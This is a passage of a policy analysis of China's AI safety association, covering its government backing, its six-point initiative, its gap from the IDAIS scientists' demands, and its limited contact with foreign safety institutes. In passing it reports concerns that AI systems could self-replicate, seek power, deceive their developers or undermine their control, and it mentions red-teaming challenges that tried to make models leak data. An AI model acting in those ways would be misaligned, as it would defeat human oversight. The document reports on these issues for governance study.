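The clearest early claim of official backing came the day before the launch. On 10 February 2025 Fu Ying shared a session with Yoshua Bengio at a Paris forum organised by the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British think tank. When someone asked why China had no AI safety institute, she answered that China had already set up an equivalent "with government support". *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), a record of her remarks by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, contains the claim in both Chinese and English, so she was willing to have Chinese officials read it.

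According to the AI Frontiers article, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) has publicly confirmed that the association has government backing. The article does not give the official's name, the date or the occasion, so it is unclear whether the official was announcing a policy or answering a question from the audience. Still, a public statement by a serving official is better evidence than anything available at the launch.

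The confirmation also fits the suspicion of Singer and colleagues that the NDRC is the department behind the association. None of the eight members belongs to the NDRC, so an NDRC official would have had no institutional reason to vouch for them unless the commission was involved in the arrangement or at least knew about it. The commission also has its own interest in AI diplomacy. In July 2026 it and other departments issued a plan for international cooperation on AI, which includes improving access to data and computing power and promoting open-source development, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). An economic planning body with those priorities would more naturally support an association that speaks for China abroad than one that told Chinese developers to slow down.

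But "support" could mean that someone in authority let the organisers use China's name, that the government pays for something, or that a department has given the association a task and is responsible for the results.

The Chinese government almost certainly gave its permission. If it had objected, two ministry think tanks and two of China's leading universities would hardly have presented themselves as the national counterpart of the British institute at an official side event of a summit that a vice-premier attended. No official seems to have contradicted them by July 2026, seventeen months after the event.

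There is no evidence that the state funds the association directly or has assigned it a task. The association's lack of a budget is some evidence against direct funding, although the state funds the members and so pays for the association indirectly. The government has not published a decree, charter or mandate for the association or named a supervising ministry. The association's legal form is unknown. It may have none, in which case it could not easily employ anyone or sign an agreement with a foreign institute, and a member would have to do so on its behalf.

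Official descriptions of the association have come to put slightly less emphasis on the state's role. In February 2025 the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University wrote that the research institutions had established the association "under the support of the Chinese government". In July 2026 the same institute wrote that the members had initiated it jointly, and did not mention the government's support. One missing phrase is weak evidence of a change, particularly as the later text also describes the association as "representing China". But clearly no ministry had come forward in the meantime that the institute could name.

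### Why a network

In Paris, Fu Ying gave her own explanation for why China had formed a network instead of a single institute. She said many government departments, research institutions and companies in China were already working on AI safety. A single institute would have excluded most of them, but a network, she said, would let all of them take part, share information, build up their abilities and join international discussions.

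The Carnegie researchers explained the same choice from the state's side, saying that with a coalition the government could raise the profile of several rival institutions without favoring one of them.

Fu Ying's account does not fit the membership very well. She mentioned companies, but no company is a member. The launch report ended its list of members with "etc.", which suggested that others might join, but the list was the same seventeen months later. Two city bodies created for AI safety are not members. If the organisers aimed to let everybody in, they have made little use of the freedom that a network gave them.

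The Carnegie reading does better because it explains why the members are the large parent institutions and why the government avoided naming a head. Its weak point is that Tsinghua has won anyway. But the government did not have to announce this or defend it to Peking University or Shanghai, and the rivals did not have to accept it formally. A ministry that later regrets the choice can also reverse it without closing an institution. Fu Ying may have been sincere about inclusion, while the design may have appealed to officials because it let them avoid naming a head.

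Some other countries have also built their AI safety institutes as networks. The Canadian government set up its institute in November 2024 to work largely through existing research organisations. France's INESIA brings together four public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the computer science institute Inria, without creating a new legal entity. India chose a "hub and spoke" model in which universities and other partners do the research.

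The Chinese association differs from the Canadian, French and Indian institutes in who is accountable for it. Canada's industry minister announced the Canadian institute, with C$50 million over five years. In France, the prime minister's security secretariat and a directorate of the economy ministry steer INESIA. India's institute is part of a national AI programme under the electronics and IT ministry. In these countries, a foreign official with a complaint or proposal, or a domestic researcher with a warning, knows which government department to approach, whereas in China both would have to start by calling a number at Tsinghua.

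The British institute is also larger. It has been part of a government department from the beginning, and its budget pays for more than 100 dedicated staff. A British official can ask it to test a model next month and expect someone to be available. Yao, Xue and Zhou each run at least one other institution, and their work for the association takes time and money that those institutions could use themselves.

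The Chinese government could change this while keeping the network. The French and Canadian coalitions have no legal existence of their own, but France's has named departments in charge and Canada's has a budget. Beijing would need only to publish a short notice naming a ministry and a sum. It had published no such notice by the summer of 2026, although the NDRC had just put its own name to a plan for international cooperation on AI.

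## What the academics ask for and what the association's text says

The association has never published a charter, so the best guide to what it wants is the six-point initiative it presented in Paris in February 2025. Singer and colleagues printed the English and Chinese versions in an appendix to their study. Several of the association's leaders had already signed much stronger texts, as individuals, at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Comparing the initiative with the IDAIS statements therefore shows what some of the same people ask for through the association and on their own.

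### The six points

The first point makes the United Nations the central platform for international consultation on AI, with AI safety institutes working beside it. Beijing usually prefers the UN, where China has a seat by right. Including the safety institutes suits the association, which wants foreign institutes to accept it as their counterpart, but a proposal that relied only on their network would have left the association without a place.

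The second point, on misuse, reuses the government's wording. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative (*全球人工智能治理倡议*), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs opposed using a technological lead in AI to manipulate public opinion, spread false information and interfere in other countries' affairs. It also called for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremists and international criminal gangs. Almost any government would agree about terrorists, but the line on public opinion is a complaint about countries with a lead in AI, which in 2023 mostly meant the United States. Foreign readers could mistake it for a general worry about fake videos at election time.

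The third point, on red lines and early warning, is closest to what the academics had been saying. An early warning is a sign that a system is getting close to a red line. Two phrases in this part of the Paris text, "early-warning thresholds" and "scientific consensus on risks and red lines", had appeared five months earlier in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying signed in Venice.

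Under the Venice statement, a model below a threshold would need only limited testing. The developer of a model above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince scientists that the system is safe, and states could require independent experts to approve that case before any further training or release. The association's text uses the same vocabulary but leaves out this procedure.

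IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the product of the Beijing meeting, calls for governments to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Those levers were to come from a government register of powerful models and large training runs. The Paris text also echoes the phrase, but its six points include no register.

Information sharing and technical safeguards, the fourth and fifth points, are hard to object to. The governments that met in San Francisco had already agreed to share information. The difficulty is in deciding what to share, because reporting an accident may harm a developer far more than publishing a research paper would. The Venice signatories had specified incident reports and disclosures about models. On safeguards, the Beijing signatories had repeated the call in Yao and Xue's 2023 paper to spend a third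 of AI research budgets on safety, but the six points include no such target.

The last point, capacity-building, means helping poorer countries to develop and use AI. China has championed this at the UN. In Paris, Fu Ying said that more than 140 countries had supported a Chinese-led resolution on it in July 2024, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying's Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025), the English record of her remarks. The scientists at IDAIS also wanted people everywhere to share the benefits of AI, but capacity-building was never among their main demands. By including it, the association could offer developing countries something they want more than warnings about losing control of AI.

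The initiative takes some of its terms from the scientists' statements, and much of the rest follows the government's diplomacy and priorities.

### English and Chinese

The English version of the initiative mentions early-warning "thresholds" and the manipulation of public opinion, but the Chinese version mentions neither.

A threshold obliges somebody to measure a model and act on the result, so the drafters may have left thresholds out to spare Chinese officials and companies that obligation. A similar motive does not explain why the Chinese version leaves out public opinion. The foreign ministry's own Chinese text contains the phrase 操纵舆论 (manipulating public opinion), so the drafters had an approved expression available and would have kept it if they had tailored the Chinese version to please Beijing.

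Loose translation is probably a better explanation. Bilingual texts from the same circle of people contain mismatches that nobody could have wanted. For example, the scientists who met in London in April 2026 wrote in English that "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" were at stake. The official Chinese translation, printed in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. No political motive would explain lowering the sum and raising the death toll.

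The gaps therefore suggest that nobody compared the two versions of the Paris text line by line, as diplomats do with a treaty. This fits the impression that the association started in a hurry and without a secretariat. The gaps cannot show which version came first, who added or removed the words, or whether a ministry approved either one. In practice, if a British official quotes the "thresholds" to a Chinese ministry, the ministry can truthfully reply that its copy does not mention any.

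### Who signed at IDAIS

The seven people whom AI Frontiers named as the association's leaders have very different records at IDAIS. The table uses the organisers' lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four meetings. For London it uses Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which names only two Chinese signatories, Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Zhang Ya-Qin. A question mark means it is unclear whether the person signed.

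| Leader | Oxford, Oct 2023 | Beijing, Mar 2024 | Venice, Sep 2024 | Shanghai, Jul 2025 | London, Apr 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Xue Lan | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | ? |
| Fu Ying | – | Signed | Signed | Signed | ? |
| Zeng Yi | Signed | Signed | Signed | – | ? |
| Xu Wei | – | – | – | Signed | ? |
| Wei Kai | – | – | – | Signed | ? |
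| Zhou Bowen | – | – | – | Attended | ? |

Yao is the only one who certainly signed all five. Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting, which his Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted, but is not on the list of signatories. Wei Kai's signature is more surprising because his employer, CAICT, belongs to the industry ministry. His colleague Hu Naying also signed.

A few people from Chinese companies have also signed. Those who signed in Beijing included Li Hang, head of research at TikTok's owner, ByteDance. A co-founder of the model developer StepFun signed in Shanghai. Nobody from DeepSeek or Alibaba is on any of the first four lists of signatories.

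### What they signed

The Oxford statement came out on 31 October 2023, just before the Bletchley summit. According to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, published by CHAI, Stuart Russell's research centre in California, the signatories recommended "mandatory registration" for creating, selling or using models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies and models derived from them. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres and track AI incidents.

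In Beijing the scientists listed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or take actions to gain undue power. None should substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. None should be able to keep misleading its designers or regulators about how close it is to doing these things. The scientists said developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross these lines.

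The Beijing signatories also proposed enforcing the lines across borders through an international audit. It would check whether a country's domestic rules met global standards, and access to global markets would depend on passing it. They also asked for multilateral institutions "with enforcement mechanisms". These are large demands from a group that included a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs.

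The Venice signatories made the most detailed proposals. They asked for an international body to bring together national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopted a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires". Over time, this body could help enforce the rules, for example by limiting market access. The signatories also wanted states to require developers to test their systems regularly and to give independent auditors enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developers' claims. Their long-term goal was an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

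The academics acknowledged that some of this was not yet possible. One state cannot easily check what another has trained in its data centres, so they proposed international funds for research on verification, including mechanisms built into AI chips. They hoped such methods would one day let states check one another's declarations of large training runs, as earlier verification methods had made some agreements between rivals possible.

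The Shanghai statement of July 2025 was the first issued after the association's launch. It focuses on deception because the signatories believed some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They called for compulsory safety evaluations of advanced models and monitoring before and after release. They also wanted "Global Verifiable Red Lines", with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. Two of the association's members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, were partners in the meeting.

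The London statement of April 2026 was narrower and more urgent. Its signatories expected terrorists, criminals and even lone individuals to gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year, and biological misuse to follow soon after. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They also wanted compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material, and early access for the authorities to models that might help people make dangerous pathogens.

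Unlike the scientists in Venice and Shanghai, the London signatories did not ask for a new international body. They gave the United States and China special responsibility for coordinating and left testing to each country. The threat they focused on, terrorists with capable AI models, may explain the difference. Two governments that distrust each other can both fear this threat and act against it without letting anyone inspect their own laboratories. The signatories still called for law over voluntary promises as clearly as any of the earlier statements had.

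### Law, inspection and an agency

The academics have asked for binding limits at each of these meetings. They have also asked for some kind of inspection. The audit proposed in Beijing would have examined a country's rules, and the auditors proposed in Venice would have examined companies. Nobody proposed sending foreign inspectors into Chinese or American data centres, and the closest proposal was for research on ways for states to check each other remotely. At the Beijing, Venice and Shanghai meetings, the academics asked for an international institution.

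The association's initiative includes none of the three. Under it, countries would consult at the UN, share information and build consensus on where the red lines are. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had signed a list of five red lines eleven months earlier.

The omission is ordinary by the standards of the British institute, which has no regulatory powers either. A demand for inspection would have been odd in the association's first public document. The omission still needs explaining, because the people who left out all such demands had signed them as individuals.

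One explanation is that a body that speaks for China has to stay within what the Chinese government has already said. This fits well with the text's reused phrases about public opinion and terrorists and its emphasis on capacity-building. AI Frontiers judged that the association mainly represents China abroad, and such a body cannot announce that Beijing will accept foreign audits when Beijing has not agreed to any.

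But official language left more room than the association used. In the Global AI Governance Initiative, as quoted by MIRI, the government supported UN discussions on establishing "an international institution to govern AI". China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The association could have repeated either line without risk. Perhaps its drafters thought proposing new institutions was the foreign ministry's business, which would be sensible for an organisation that no ministry had claimed. So the limits of official language better explain why the association's text omits audits than why it omits an international institution.

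The other explanation is that the academics prefer voluntary cooperation. Groups usually negotiate joint statements, and some people sign even though they dislike parts of the text. The academics may see global enforcement as a distant ideal, and research exchanges and shared tests as the only realistic start. Some speakers at the Paris launch, such as Shen Weixing, plainly wanted lighter governance.

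It is hard to believe that the leading figures are satisfied with voluntary cooperation. Yao has signed five times in two and a half years, and Xue and Fu signed again five months after the association's launch. Zeng, Guan and colleagues argued in a paper for red lines that would prevent existential risks by "constraining and regulating" advanced AI and the people behind it. Zeng also endorsed *We urgently call for international red lines to prevent unacceptable AI risks*, an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly session that opened in September 2025. On a panel in April 2026, Xue complained that existing regional and bilateral agreements on AI were fragmented and less effective than they should be, according to MIRI's collection.

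The academics do not seem to have made these demands only to foreign audiences. After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, IDAIS participants presented their statements to senior Chinese officials and company executives. Tsinghua AIR, an institute for industrial AI research that Zhang founded, published the London declaration in Chinese on the university's website, including the sentence about a legal compact, so individuals can evidently say such things publicly in China.

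The first explanation is therefore more convincing, though the drafters were more cautious than they needed to be. The academics agreed to much less as an association than they had as individuals.

### Fu Ying and open models

The day before the launch, Fu Ying took her best-known position on a technical question, whether developers should release their models openly. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Others keep the weights secret and sell access. At the Tony Blair Institute's forum, Fu said that openness was risky but helped people find and fix safety flaws quickly, and that it fitted the Chinese belief that technology should benefit the people. The complete opacity of some large companies' models worried her more than openness did.

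Yoshua Bengio, Fu's fellow speaker, feared that bad actors would misuse open models, though he accepted that openness made problems easier to find. This account comes from Tsinghua CISS, Fu's own centre, and Bengio might have given more weight to the risk of misuse.

Fu's argument is strong for ordinary software, where a developer who learns of a flaw can send everyone a fix. But a developer cannot fix or recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded, and those people can remove its safeguards. Opacity is a real problem, but there are other ways to deal with it. Under the Venice statement, which Fu had signed, auditors would see a company's systems and records without the company publishing anything.

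Fu's position suited Chinese industry well. DeepSeek gave its celebrated model away, while the leading American companies mostly kept theirs closed. She made little effort to hide the connection, presenting her view as that of China's "academic community and enterprises". The Chinese version published by the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University makes the contrast sharper by referring to the opaque models of big companies "in some countries" (有些国家), words that the English omits. Fu, the association's best-known champion abroad, sided with Chinese companies on an issue where their interests seemed to conflict with safety, though she may have believed everything she said.

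Her view need not contradict the statements she had signed. The Beijing signatories wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading, and she could think that today's open models are not dangerous enough to count. The Chinese record supports this reading, because it limits her defence of open source to "the present stage" (现阶段). The English version leaves out this phrase too.

By April 2026 some of her colleagues seem to have decided that the stage was ending. In London, Yao and Zhang signed the declaration, which reported that frontier systems could find and exploit weaknesses in every major operating system and browser. It called delays before release "particularly important for frontier open-weight releases, which are irreversible". For biology, it recommended filtering the most dangerous knowledge out of open models' training data, one of the few protections that might survive publication,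 but acknowledged that this would not be enough for long. These measures would most burden companies that publish their models' weights, and many of the leading ones are Chinese.

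## Dealings with foreign safety institutes and summits

After its launch in Paris, the association next appeared internationally at WAIC, the AI conference in Shanghai, in July 2025 and July 2026. It had little visible presence at the international AI summit held in New Delhi between those two conferences.

### Panels in Shanghai, July 2025

WAIC was an almost entirely domestic event until 2025, when many more foreigners attended. The association hosted several panels there that year, including one on how people and AI can live in harmony and another on how the world should govern AI. AI Frontiers reported that the panels were well attended and that Chinese and foreign experts discussed some unusually advanced subjects. These included technical verification, meaning ways for a country to check another's claims about its AI, and the risk that AI agents, programs that act on their own, could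 cause harm across whole systems.

The article did not name the foreign speakers or mention anyone from a safety institute. It suggested that many people in the audience were hearing these ideas for the first time. If so, the panels may have been as useful to Chinese listeners as to the visitors.

The panels produced no agreement with any foreign body. The only commitments made under the association's name at the conference were renewed safety pledges from Chinese companies. Yao, Xue and Fu signed a joint statement with foreign scientists in Shanghai that month, but they did so through IDAIS.

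### New Delhi, February 2026

The AI Impact Summit of 16–21 February 2026 was the fourth in the series that began at Bletchley. Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, led the Chinese delegation, which a vice-premier had led in Paris. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* described a smaller delegation with fewer speeches and announcements, and contrasted this with the association's prominent launch a year earlier. The summit fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may partly explain the difference. Reports before the summit had also suggested that China meant to watch and learn rather than dominate.

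Liang Zheng, vice dean of Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua (I-AIIG), was the Chinese expert in one of the summit's working groups, according to I-AIIG (2026). He took part in several rounds of preparatory talks and made detailed recommendations on the summit's final documents. Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher, travelled with the delegation. He attended an official side event, "Frontier AI Safety Science Dialogue", which the American think tank Brookings co-hosted, and met experts from the University of Oxford.

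The account does not mention the association. A holiday can explain why few people went, but not why those who did go didn't use the association's name. China had presented the association in Paris for occasions like this one, an official side event on frontier safety attended by foreign experts. I-AIIG may have wanted the credit for its own staff. But if even the institute that organised the launch found the name unnecessary, foreign participants had little reason to look for it.

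The New Delhi summit offered the association less than the Paris summit had. The New Delhi Declaration did not mention frontier AI, and AI developers promised mainly to share data on how people use their systems and to improve testing in many languages. China promoted global governance, open source and help for developing countries, and it did not need a safety institute to do so.

### A closed-door evening, July 2026

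The association's most substantial international event so far was the workshop on testing, standards and cooperation held on 18 July 2026 during WAIC, with four co-hosts, three of them from Tsinghua. According to the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, Yao named three kinds of risk in his opening remarks: misuse, "long-horizon loss of control" and "cognitive erosion", by which he presumably meant that people who rely on AI may come to think less well for themselves. He argued that no country can make AI safe alone and that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can repeat.

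Xue then spoke about assessing countries' AI capabilities, Xu Wei about safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory about a "Safety Capability Maturity Model". The open discussion covered testing methods, the role of safety research institutions, and mutual recognition of standards. Mutual recognition usually means that one country accepts checks carried out in another, so developers don't have to repeat them. Such an agreement would be valuable, and it requires someone on each side with the authority to accept the other's results.

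The more than 70 participants included members of WAIC delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, as well as science officials from foreign embassies. This is the best evidence that the association can attract foreign officials to a meeting. Four of those countries have safety institutes in the international network. However, the organisers named no foreign participants, and members of a conference delegation do not necessarily represent a safety institute. Most of the visitors were in Shanghai for WAIC anyway.

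The organisers reported no agreement, joint statement or date for another meeting, though participants may have made progress in private that they could not publish. The programme had at least become more practical since 2025. It covered testing methods, which are the daily work of the British and American institutes, so their staff would have had more to contribute to it than to a discussion about harmony between AI and humanity.

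### Still outside the network

The international network of institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. After talks in San Diego in December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the new name as part of a renewed focus on the science of testing. The American institute was the network's first chair, and Britain later became its coordinator.

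The members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine-learning conference. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the same ten members as in 2024, and neither China nor the association is among them.

The Seoul meeting coincided with the network's first guidance document, written for independent organisations that test AI models. It explains how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks and keep settings and scoring comparable. It also covers "capability elicitation", which means getting a model to show the most it can do, because a dangerous model can look harmless if testers don't try hard enough. The network plans to work on AI agents next. Much of this overlaps with what the association's guests discussed in Shanghai, so two groups are now working separately on the same questions.

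There is no published evidence that the association has taken part in the network's joint testing either. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues expected it to struggle to find institutes willing to do joint tests, which they considered politically sensitive but potentially important. Nothing the association has announced since contradicts this.

No government has published a reason for China's absence from the network, so the available explanations come from commentators. It is unclear whether the association ever asked to join. The newsletter Geopolitechs reported that the Chinese delegation in Paris believed the Biden administration had used the network to standardise model testing within the West. They thought this would create a regulatory framework in all but name, without China. The newsletter's author expected little change under Trump. Some Chinese experts worried that China would respond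 by building its own standards, and that AI governance would split into blocs as internet and data governance had.

The new guidance partly supports this complaint. If testers around the world adopt the network's methods, Chinese testers may one day have to follow rules they had no part in writing. But the guidance is only advice, and anyone can use it. Chinese researchers already use some of the members' tools. AI Frontiers noted that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, to run the frontier risk tests it published in 2025. Staying outside the network therefore limits China's say in the methods much more than its access to them.

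China has presented CnAISDA as its equivalent of an institute since February 2025, and the membership has not changed. This is further evidence that the lack of an institute was never the main obstacle to China joining, though the members may also doubt that a network without staff counts as an institute.

### Contacts through individual members

The closest any of the association's members has come to the network's testing was through Singapore, before the association existed. In November and December 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a "red-teaming" challenge, in which more than 350 participants from nine countries tried to make four large language models produce stereotypes, in English and in regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* lists BAAI as the Chinese partner, responsible for English and Chinese.

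Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) described initiatives like this one as support for the network's testing work. So a Chinese laboratory contributed indirectly to that work while China was outside the network. The subject probably made this easier, because tests for stereotypes require knowledge of the language and culture and don't reveal how to build weapons.

IMDA ran the challenge again in January 2026, a year after the Paris launch, this time to see whether people could trick AI applications into leaking data. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) names Concordia AI as the Chinese partner. Concordia AI does not belong to the association, so a government with a seat in the network had chosen a Chinese partner from outside it for a safety test. IMDA gave no reason for the change. An obvious possible reason is that the United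 States had put BAAI on a trade blacklist in the meantime, but Concordia AI also has good foreign contacts and could have won the role on its merits.

Singer and colleagues wrote that the British institute had previously approached Chinese organisations, but did not say which ones or what resulted.

Fu Ying's security research centre at Tsinghua has a much longer record. According to CISS (2026), the centre and Brookings held the fourteenth round of their dialogue on AI and international security in Munich on 11–12 February 2026, with more than 40 participants. They worked on what each side means by "loss of control", how to grade AI risks, and misuse by non-state groups. The dialogue is clearly older than the association, since fourteen rounds would not have taken place within a year, and it continued under its own name after the association's launch.

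Cooperation between allied institutes goes much further than this. In January 2026 the US State Department ran a four-day exchange at South Korea's AI safety institute on how AI changes the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Korea AISI's *[워크숍 업데이트] 인공지능안전연구소와 미국 전문가, CBRN 분야 AI 안보 관련 논의 개최* (2026) reports that about 30 of the institute's researchers took part, along with 11 Americans, some of them from two national laboratories and the American institute. The exchange followed up on a workshop in California in August 2025. The association has not announced anything comparable with another country.

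### The Entity List

On 25 March 2025, six weeks after the association's launch, the US Commerce Department added 80 organisations, including BAAI, to its Entity List. The government said the Chinese organisations had sought advanced knowledge of supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*.

BAAI protested that it was a "private non-profit scientific research institution", a strange description of a laboratory backed by Beijing's city government and a national ministry. *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List* (Cheng, 2025), in the state-owned *China Daily*, reported a better argument from BAAI's statement, that its research was open to the public and that it had taken an active part in international dialogues on AI safety. The second point is certainly true, since BAAI co-hosted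 the IDAIS meeting in Beijing.

Organisations under American jurisdiction need a licence to trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. American scientists can still speak at BAAI's conference or sign a statement alongside its chairman without one. Joint testing is less clear-cut, because testers share software, data and sometimes models, and it is not obvious which of these count as technology. University lawyers who have to decide quickly will probably refuse permission for it. According to AI Frontiers, the boundaries were unclear enough for the listing to deter even permitted cooperation.

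BAAI's listing makes it harder for a foreign institute to work with the association than with a single member such as Tsinghua. An institute that deals directly with Tsinghua can leave BAAI out. If it joins a project with the association, BAAI may be entitled to take part, and the institute's lawyers have to consider the listing.

BAAI will also find it difficult to get off the list. A committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, makes the decision. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2025), it adds an organisation by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep BAAI on the list.

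By the summer of 2026, the most frequent request from Chinese contacts was for the United States to remove firms from its sanctions, export-control and risk lists, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, a set of observations by Alvin Wang Graylin, Triolo and colleagues for the Asia Society. Graylin favoured a trial in which Washington would conditionally remove a few less sensitive firms. He acknowledged the opposing argument that the United States would be giving up something real in return for goodwill.

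American lists have also begun to affect academic life. In March 2026 the China Association for Science and Technology and other Chinese scientific groups boycotted a leading AI conference because it had cited a US sanctions list in barring some Chinese scholars from submitting papers. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* did not identify the list, which may not have been the one that includes BAAI. The case still shows that trade restrictions can lead a conference to refuse papers, and most safety researchers in the two countries know each other's work through papers.

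### American priorities and mutual distrust

Singer and colleagues wrote that the American institute had a difficult few months in early 2025. Its founding director resigned soon after Trump took office, and the administration cut back the aid agency that was to deliver $3.8 million of the $11 million promised for the network. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation but kept many of its core functions. At the New Delhi summit, the American delegation explicitly rejected global governance of AI.

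These changes do not fully explain the lack of contact with the association. The renamed American institute sent people to Korea in January 2026 to discuss some of the most sensitive risks, so it still works with foreign counterparts. It has become more selective about the purpose of this work, and China was unlikely to be among its partners even under Biden.

Part of the American reluctance is technical. To find out whether a model can help someone make a weapon, testers need good questions about weapon-making and ways to get around the model's safeguards. The same material would help anyone who wanted to misuse a model or improve one for military use. Even friendly institutes worry about this. In one of the articles that accompanied the Seoul meeting, Canada's institute argued for openness about testing methods but wanted testers to withhold sensitive data on weapons and cyberattacks, as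 well as ways to break safeguards.

Graylin's Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Several argued that if Washington cared about safety, it would let Chinese laboratories buy more computing power, because developers who are short of it cut back on testing. This argument serves their interests, since the same chips would also train stronger models. But they are probably right that a developer short of chips will cut back on tests before it cuts back on the model itself.

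Some kinds of cooperation need little trust. Graylin was impressed by a proposal at WAIC 2026 for common terms, shared test suites and a standard way of reporting incidents, which would not require the two countries to adopt the same laws. The precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet warships and which both sides signed while expecting to remain enemies. Several people he met also liked the idea of an international safety-testing standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's work. He thought proposals about terrorists and criminals had better prospects in China than proposals about AI escaping human control, which is a problem for Yao and Zeng.

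### What the shared name adds

The members could have done nearly all of this without the association. Tsinghua's institutes could have hosted the evening in Shanghai themselves. BAAI worked with Singapore before the association existed, and the Munich dialogue began even earlier. The academics have been signing joint texts with foreign scientists, at IDAIS and elsewhere, since 2023. Xue's institute did not need the association in New Delhi.

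The association's best argument is still that it offers a single contact, or "docking point", as Singer and colleagues called it. It is easier for a British official to explain to her minister why she accepted an invitation from "China's equivalent" of her own institute than one from a professor to a seminar. The same reasoning may have drawn the embassy officials who attended the July 2026 workshop, although Tsinghua's name would probably have drawn many of them anyway.

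Foreigners do not yet treat the association as the main point of contact on AI safety in China. Paul Triolo, writing with Graylin and colleagues, called its launch an important milestone, and he was more impressed than most by what China has built since. But he listed it as one of several Chinese safety institutions he saw at WAIC 2026, alongside Shanghai AI Laboratory, Xue's institute, Zeng's institute in Beijing, CAICT and a national standards committee. He thought that "Where is China's AI Safety Institute?" might have been the wrong question, because different organisations now do different parts of the job. Even if he is right, foreign officials still have to decide which one to contact.

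A foreign institute seeking a joint test would work with whichever member has the laboratory and the models, most likely Shanghai AI Laboratory. The association could still help by making the request look official in China, so that researchers in Shanghai would know they were allowed to respond. Nobody has publicly tried this.

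## Government channels for AI diplomacy and the association's place in them

In 2026 China helped create two new intergovernmental channels on AI, an international organisation headquartered in Shanghai and a series of talks with the United States. Governments make commitments there, so the channels test the association's claim to represent China more strictly than a workshop does.

Ministers and heads of state represent their countries in these channels, so a national safety institute such as Britain's would not be expected to sign a treaty. It might well advise the negotiators, draft technical passages or carry out part of an agreement, so the relevant question is whether the association or its experts had any of these roles.

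### A new organisation in Shanghai

Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at WAIC in July 2025, five months after the association's launch. Xi Jinping promoted it that November at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), according to Asia Society's analysis of how the Chinese and American governments handle AI, *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026).

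Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation meant to promote cooperation on AI and keep it developing in a "beneficial, safe and equitable direction". But the promises Xi made when he opened WAIC the next day were nearly all about development. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which relayed a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin, lists 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, centres for AI applications with six groups of countries, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi also promised that China would improve its own laws and ethical guidelines to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". Neither the published aims nor the pledges include testing powerful models, agreeing on red lines or reporting accidents.

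WAICO's membership helps to explain this. The press named Russia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Laos, Indonesia, Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon among the founders, and none of these nine belongs to the international network of safety institutes. Xi called WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026). Most governments in that group have no domestic company that could build a dangerous model. They have more use for training places and weather warnings than for advice on how to stop an AI system from deceiving its developers.

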